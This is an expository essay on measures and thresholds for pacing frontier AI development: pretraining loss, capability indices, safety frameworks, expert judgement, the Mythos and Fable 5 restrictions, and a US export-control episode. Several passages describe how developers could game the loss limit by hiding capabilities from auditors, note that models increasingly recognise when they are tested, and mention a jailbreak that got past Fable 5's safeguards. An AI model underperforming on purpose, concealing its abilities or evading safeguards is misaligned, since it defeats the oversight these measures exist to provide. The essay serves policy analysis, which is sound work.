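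Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text that the developer kept out of training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

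loss = −(1/N) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to pace the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data, and that the industry should therefore track progress on that process. Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but Pachocki published OpenAI's because he thought the need for shared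 safety measures outweighed the help to competitors.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what these capabilities will be, and he warns that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well by then, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

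This proposal is attractive because a fall in loss has so far come with improvement in many skills at once, including some that no one had predicted, whereas a biology test can detect only biological skill. But this generality also makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window is an extrapolation from recent progress, and no one has linked it to a particular harm.

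Loss has also started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR report written with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI had measured for its models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window. At the new rate they would take less than seven weeks, so if a company reviewed its risks every three months, its models could pass through the window between reviews.

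The cause of the change is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI most likely failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. If gw is right, the fast rate may not last. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test text was small.

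The dispute over the limit itself mostly concerns what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit, which the Japanese site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. A cap on loss would also push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

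Kaplan supports the first point with scores on a capability index that Anthropic calculates from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Their loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

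Loss and capability often move together. An article in the Chinese outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic's graphs end with three unreleased models, the latest of which, from November, had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than the company's best public model. A low loss is therefore a reasonable warning sign, although a high loss offers little reassurance.

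Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining will lead companies to put their researchers and chips into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns it a reward, which may include habits its designers did not want. Pachocki partly foresaw this, listing progress outside pretraining among the challenges for his own proposal. His wording also allows for measurements other than perplexity, but he did not specify them, and whether the objection is fatal depends on what they are.

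#### Whose tokens, and whose text

A limit on pretraining loss that applies to all developers also needs a common unit, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token comes out lower.

Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 350 for each model. If one developer splits the page into 500 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 700, its model's loss is 0.50. A limit on loss per token set between these values would require the second developer to stop and allow the first to continue, even though neither model is better than the other.

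The arithmetic is easy to fix, for instance by dividing the total by the number of characters in the page. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam defended Pachocki's idea, saying that adjusting was not hard and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim accepted that Pachocki's wording left room for an adjustment, but objected that a good-faith proposal should not leave rivals to explain why the rule must change to be fair. OpenAI's own series may have the same problem, because the company changed how it splits text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was not sure that the graph corrects for this.

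The choice of test text is harder to settle. Each company measures loss on its own code, so according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. A shared text would help, but a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Two developers with equally capable models could get different losses because one had trained on more code. Patel and Han abandoned loss as a measure because they were comparing models trained on different data.

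#### Gaming the number, and whether that matters

Companies normally want their test results to look good, but under a loss limit they would want their models to look slightly worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z because it gives every token containing one a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would comply with any limit.

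That trick would be easy to notice, and they worry more about subtler cases. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once instead of just the next one, or add data that makes the model worse at predicting the test text without harming its useful skills. It might have honest reasons for either. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and might also have to give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

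In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a company could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging the number would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless support a limit on loss. They assess a simple version in which no company trains a model with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They expect that people would catch blatant gaming and could amend the standard. They think the limit is incomplete because it neglects reinforcement learning, but still better than none unless it crowds out something better. They prefer other proposals, though, partly because companies would keep discovering improvements they could use as soon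 as the limit ended. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

The AI Futures Project's own analysis gives another reason to doubt the limit. The group finds it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. If so, developers could reach the outcome that most worries the group without crossing the limit.

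Larsen and colleagues disagree with Kaplan largely because they want the indicator for a different purpose. They already believe that AI development should slow down now, so they need a number that is hard to dispute and that companies can agree not to exceed. The number doesn't have to detect danger, so it matters little to them that no one knows what happens at a loss of 0.70. Someone who wants to continue until the danger is near needs an indicator that detects when it is, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 seriously weakens the case for using loss that way.

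### Capability tests

The most direct approach is to test whether a model can do the dangerous thing, or something close to it. The result reflects everything that went into the model, including better algorithms and reinforcement learning. But by the time a company can run the test, it has already paid for the training and has a model that somebody could steal or its own staff could use.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. The exam was therefore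 useful for comparing models only during the few years when their scores were rising from near chance to near this limit.

Under a threshold rule, a company that wants to show its model is still below a capability threshold needs a test that the model fails, because failure puts an upper bound on what the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rest partly on such bounds, and that fewer and fewer tests are hard enough to provide them. The post suggests trying problems that nobody has solved. Solving one would show that a model is highly capable, but a model that fails might still be able to help with a weapon.

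METR has run into the same difficulty in measuring AI research skills. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported from tests of public models that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR therefore has to find people to do the tasks and time them, which becomes slow and expensive when a task takes days. For some tasks, no person succeeded and METR had to estimate the time.

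*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to see how much this uncertainty matters. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 40 hours might then have a true horizon as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

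If a developer promised to act at 40 hours, it would therefore be very unclear what level of ability would trigger the rule. If horizons doubled every four months, an error of that size would shift the date of crossing by almost five months either way. The stable doubling time suits a rule about the speed of progress better than one about a model's level of ability. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time as well.

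### Composite indices

One remedy for saturated tests is to combine many of them into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, does this using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. A guide to the index, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that Anthropic used a version of it, with some internal tests added, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

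The method gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It then assumes that the model's score on the test follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a test has a difficulty (D) of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability (C) of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 95%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still go on the same scale, provided enough other models link their tests. When a test becomes too easy, Epoch can add a harder one without starting again.

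Epoch's scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore means that a model is as capable as GPT-5 on these tests, but it doesn't measure harm. A rule based only on average ability would also miss a sharp improvement in a particular area, such as virology, if the average barely moved.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists models' scores on a capabilities index, with margins of error, up to the end of 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, so a threshold of 150 would have covered only GPT-5.1. But the plausible range is 148.8 to 152.0 for GPT-5.1 and 146.6 to 152.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the data do not show which is more capable. Epoch gives o3 a score of about 147, while Anthropic's version of the index gives it 149, so a threshold of 148 would have covered o3 only under Anthropic's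 version.

A measured rate of change depends on what counts as the frontier. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist questions attributing Anthropic's later jump to AI systems helping with research, since the same advance in reinforcement learning might simply have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

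A doubling in the pace of progress meets Anthropic's research threshold only if automation plausibly explains it. An index can measure the doubling, but someone has to decide what caused it.

The indices and the loss figures conflict on whether progress sped up in 2026. In *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Swedish site Techkoll reports on a December 5 METR note about the discrepancy. OpenAI's loss shows a break in the trend, while the ECI and a second index, the MCI, do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers. If that is right, two companies watching the same models could reach opposite conclusions in good faith because one defined its speed limit in terms of loss and the other used an index.

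Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These bear more directly on the danger of AI development escaping human control than any exam score does. But they describe what happens inside a company, so outsiders have to rely on the company's figures or on the independent evaluators that Anthropic says it will admit. Using several measures also requires deciding what to do when they disagree. If a rule leaves this open, people have to use judgment when interpreting the measures instead of when choosing them.

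### Levels set too low

A rule can also set its threshold so low that existing systems exceed it from the start. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Like Karnofsky's buffer, the precursor clause is meant to take effect before the feared capability arrives. The magazine Reason objected in the title of a November 2026 article that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI".

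If that reading of the bill is correct, some existing systems already meet its threshold, and passing it would effectively ban them. Its supporters would have to argue from present evidence that serious danger from these systems is already likely enough to justify losing everything people use them for. Some may well believe this, and since the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, they may not regard its reach as a drafting mistake. But for anyone who thinks the danger begins with much stronger systems, almost every case the clause caught would be a false alarm.

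Traits are also harder to adjust than numbers. Congress could correct a compute threshold that proved too low by changing an exponent. If a law names an ability without stating how much of it a system must have, it may cover weak early forms as well as dangerous later ones, and a court or an agency has to decide where the threshold lies. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to the feared event, but AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so the ban would still need a threshold for how much AI involvement to prohibit.

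A threshold can reasonably be lower when crossing it has milder consequences. Crossing the European Union's compute threshold brings only extra duties, so a false alarm takes some staff time. McCandlish could likewise recommend cutting the American threshold tenfold without asking anybody to stop work. If crossing it meant a ban, the same cut would stop work on many models that no one has shown to be dangerous.

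## Judgment when the evidence is unclear

Even if a developer chooses its test and threshold carefully, some models' results will be so close to the threshold that nobody can tell whether they have crossed it. The rule then doesn't settle what to do, so someone has to decide. Leading developers have been in this position in biology since at least the spring of 2025.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's first policy assumed that its staff could tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company remained quite unsure whether they had crossed it. It called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue convincingly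 that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. The company also supported a large laboratory trial, which was slow and still gave no clear answer.

Failing a test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose that, before testing, people put the chance that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon at 20%. A dangerous model would pass a quick biology test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 23%. These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for any test that most harmless models can pass. Such a test gave useful reassurance while models failed it, but it provides very little information now that they pass.

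METR's policy director anticipated this in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). He explained that the case for releasing a model still rested on its inability to do dangerous things, and that this case was getting harder to make for almost every kind of threat. METR had designed AI research tasks to take an expert eight hours, and the models of the time already did about as well on them as people do in their first two hours. He also worried that companies' reports didn't clearly distinguish exploring what a model can do from showing what it can't.

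### The burden of proof

Suppose two developers have the same model and the same test results, which leave the chance of danger at 23%. Whether each adds safeguards depends on who has to prove what. A developer that must add them unless it can show the chance is below 5% will add them, while one that must add them only once danger is more likely than not will do nothing.

The formula for weighing false alarms against missed ones helps somewhat in choosing a burden. At 23%, acting is better if a missed alarm would do more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false one. Few people would dispute that the ratio is higher than that when acting means adding some filters to a model that might help with a biological weapon, but many would dispute it when acting means halting development for a year.

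Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was well below the threshold in order to keep it under the ordinary safeguards. They had to identify the likely ways it could cause harm, test it for the skills involved, try to draw out those skills from a version without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer found the case insufficient, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. According to a footnote, there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold and the company still could not rule out the risk.

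That period began with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, which would slow the theft of such a large file. The system card for the two Claude 4 models shows that Anthropic released the other, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. So a company could still meet this burden of proof for at least some models.

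OpenAI reached the same result two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) said the company would treat the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, which OpenAI defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and said it had chosen the classification as a precaution.

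The two decisions look alike, but Anthropic's policy had specified in advance what the company should do if it was unsure. That matters for predicting what it will do with its next model. Even so, in its announcement about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote both that the policy required stronger safeguards whenever the company had not established that a model was far enough below the threshold, and that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. The burden of proof also still required judgment, because two senior people at the company had to decide whether the case for the model's safety was good enough, rather than whether the model was dangerous.

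Anthropic could take the precaution because its safeguards were ready. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on them when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. The classifiers added a moderate amount of computing and would sometimes block a legitimate question. If the company had had neither the safeguards nor an adequate stopgap, the same policy would have required it to withdraw the model, or even to delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would then have had a strong incentive to judge the safety case good enough.

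Requiring proof of safety also weakens one of the main arguments for threshold rules. Painter pointed out that people who think dangerous AI is far off have no reason to object to an if-then commitment, because if they are right, the condition will never be met. But if safety must be proven, safeguards are required whenever the tests are too weak to prove it, even if the sceptics are right.

A precautionary decision also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. In 2026 it conceded that its uncertainty weakened the case, because it could tell them only that it had failed to rule out a risk. The precaution has also lasted. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but nine months later it still called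 the biological evidence ambiguous.

### How much the frameworks leave open

Most developers have left themselves far more room for judgment than this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company with careful practices but a vague framework would score badly.

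The frameworks are fairly clear about how companies make decisions but much less clear about what results would require them to stop. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead. But most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a pause in development. At OpenAI, leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

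Several frameworks also take competitors' models into account. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. This is sensible in that holding back a model may protect nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it can also let risk build up over many releases. If three companies each allow themselves to add 5% to the existing risk with every release, each release raises the baseline for the next, and after 15 releases the total risk has doubled without any company breaking a rule.

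Companies can also loosen the wording over time. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, while the August version said "we may notify". Google DeepMind once described one of its AI research thresholds as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates", without saying how large the acceleration must be or which years to compare it with. Neither company clearly explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

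The wording has legal consequences now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A developer can hardly violate a promise that it "may consider" something. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language may be pragmatic while nobody knows which safeguards will work, but such language leaves outsiders having to trust the judgment of the people in charge.

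### Experts and formulas

Psychologists have spent seventy years testing how far such trust is justified. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a student would succeed at college or a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

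*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, repeated the exercise with 136 studies. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience did not change the result, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. In many of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate, but a formula is usually cheaper, and anyone can check it.

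One reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 by building formulas that imitated how individual clinicians used a set of test scores to diagnose patients. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula, unlike a clinician, always gives the same answer for the same scores.

Meehl knew that a formula could also be absurdly wrong. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick to that prediction. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but everyone can see the injury and agree on what it means.

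But experts who may overrule a formula tend to find too many broken-leg exceptions, and would usually do better to follow the formula, as Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in a 1989 article in *Science*. For AI, a real broken leg might be the discovery that a fault in the testing software had made a model fail every biology question. A chief executive's sincere belief that a model feels more trustworthy than the last one would not qualify.

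The research does not show that a fixed AI threshold must do better than a judgment call. The researchers in these studies knew which students had graduated and which prisoners had reoffended, so they could check whether a formula's scores predicted those outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI models led to a catastrophe and which did not. A committee that sets a capability threshold is also making an expert judgment, but it does so earlier, with less commercial pressure and less information.

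The advantage of consistency carries over. If a company writes down how its most careful evaluator would treat a borderline result and applies that to every model, it avoids being more lenient before a big launch than in a quiet month, though it may still make the same mistakes each time.

### When experts deserve trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying people, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments are often excellent. They looked for where they disagreed and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Experts' intuition deserves trust if their surroundings are regular enough that recognisable signs go with particular outcomes, and if they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions,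 while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. In either case, experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

The same person can meet the conditions for one part of a job and fail them for another. This distinction is useful for AI because a decision to release a model combines several judgments of very different quality.

| Judgment | When the judge learns the answer | How far past cases help |
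|---|---|---|
| Can this attack get past the safeguards? | Within minutes or days | A good deal, though attackers change their methods |
| How will the next model score on a test? | Within months | Fairly well, until the training method changes |
| Could a novice make a weapon with this model's help? | After a long trial, if at all | Little, since each model differs from the last |
| Would releasing it lead to a catastrophe? | Perhaps never | Hardly at all |

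People who attack a model's safeguards for a living are somewhat like fire commanders, because they can try a method, see at once whether it works, and try another. A safety officer judging whether a model is too dangerous to release is much more like a political forecaster, who doesn't get such quick feedback.

Precaution also removes the feedback that would help the safety officer improve. If a company adds safeguards and no attack follows, it cannot tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the model was harmless. If it leaves them off and no attack follows, it may have been lucky. An executive could make a dozen such decisions without learning whether any was right, and might well grow more confident anyway.

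Kahneman and Klein also wrote that relying on a formula makes sense only when people are confident that they have the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases, and when conditions are unlikely to change so much that the formula becomes obsolete. Judgments about catastrophic risk from AI fall well short on all four requirements. The research is therefore a reason to distrust confident experts, but it gives little support to any particular threshold. The stronger reason for a threshold is still the one from central banking, that the person deciding may be under pressure to get the answer wrong.

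### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could break into computer systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to secure their own software.

No threshold required this. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but deliberately set no threshold for it. The company preferred to keep assessing the risk and to consider giving different users different levels of access. The current version still has no threshold for help with cyberattacks.

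The decision looks like a good example of a broken-leg case, because the company acted on an important finding that its rule did not cover. Outside evidence partly supports the view that the finding was important. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A company that did only what its thresholds required could have put the model on general sale.

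Ending the restriction was also a matter of judgment. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic says that it, the American and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the new safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them for a wide range of requests. Experts get good feedback on this kind of evidence. But the company had not said in April what result would be enough, so outsiders could not check in June whether it had kept to its own standard or lowered it.

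### The Commerce Department's order

The public version was available for three days. On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone.

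In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to all of them.

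By contrast, the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

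Each side's account serves its own interests, and neither has published enough for anyone else to judge. If the jailbreak gave real access to Mythos-level hacking, it was a broken-leg exception, and the government was right to disregard the weeks of reassuring tests before the launch. If it did no more than Anthropic says, the government saw an exception where there was none. When Anthropic made the April decision, it knew its own model better than anyone, which is the best argument for letting a decision-maker use its own judgment. The government, by contrast, was acting at least partly on what another company had told it.

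### What discretion gained and lost

Judging the case on its own let the government act quickly. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 to set up a voluntary framework for examining the most advanced models for up to a month before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the export controls came ten days after the order. Agencies did not finish the framework until early August. If the danger had been as serious as the government feared, waiting for the framework would have left a dangerous model open to the public for about eight weeks. It is also unlikely that any threshold written in advance would have described this particular jailbreak.

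The June 2 order had expressly stated that it did not create any mandatory licence. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without invoking an existing power or getting a new law from Congress. Export controls were an existing power, and using them once was enough to change other companies' behaviour. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of to everyone as planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". By July 8 the administration had approved a broad release.

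Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The government had still not published the framework in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company under review may share its model with foreign governments. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress. He grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the lack of limits. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over another matter, and under secret rules it could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or let one political party use a new model before an election and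 refuse the other.

Conner is writing for an advocacy group opposed to the administration, and he presents these as possibilities, not as things that have happened. But the point applies whoever is in office. Under a published threshold, a company that thinks it has been treated worse than a competitor can compare its test results with the rule. Anthropic made this kind of complaint about GPT-5.5 but had no published standard to appeal to. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear and technical grounds, and did not ask for the government to lose the power to block a release.

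One reason to keep some of the tests secret is that a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish only the level of computing or capability at which a review begins. A company would then at least know whether its model is subject to review. The government instead plans to classify the benchmarking that determines which models the framework covers. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

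## Delayed data: what pandemic tier systems showed

Publishing a threshold lets everyone check whether a government applies it evenly, but the response can still come too late if the measurement is slow. Many governments had this problem in 2020 and 2021, when they tied restrictions on daily life to Covid-19 figures. Cases reported on a given day mostly reflect infections from a week or more earlier, and new restrictions take more days to slow the spread.

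### How much a danger grows during the lag

Suppose a city closes its restaurants when reported infections reach a set level. The lag, meaning the time between a change in the danger and the response taking effect, has several parts. The figures below are invented but realistic for 2020.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| An infected person develops symptoms | 5 |
| The person gets a test | 2 |
| The laboratory reports the result | 2 |
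| Officials confirm the trend and decide to act | 2 |
| Restaurants close and people meet less | 3 |

The total is 14 days. If infections double every d days and the total lag is L days, then by the time the response takes effect they have grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With d = 5 and L = 14, the growth factor is about seven. A city that acts on figures showing 100 new infections a day will have about 700 a day when the closures start to work. Cutting the lag to seven days would reduce the growth to 2.6-fold. If infections with a new variant doubled every 3.5 days, the 14-day lag would allow 16-fold growth. The formula holds only if growth is steady and the response stops it completely. In practice, people often become careful before any order, and many restrictions only slow the growth.

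The city can compensate by acting earlier. If its hospitals can cope with at most K infections a day, it should set the trigger at K / 2^(L/d), which is 100 when K is 700. This serves the same purpose as the buffer Karnofsky proposed for AI and has the same drawback. The city will now close restaurants unnecessarily whenever an outbreak would have peaked between 100 and 700 infections a day on its own.

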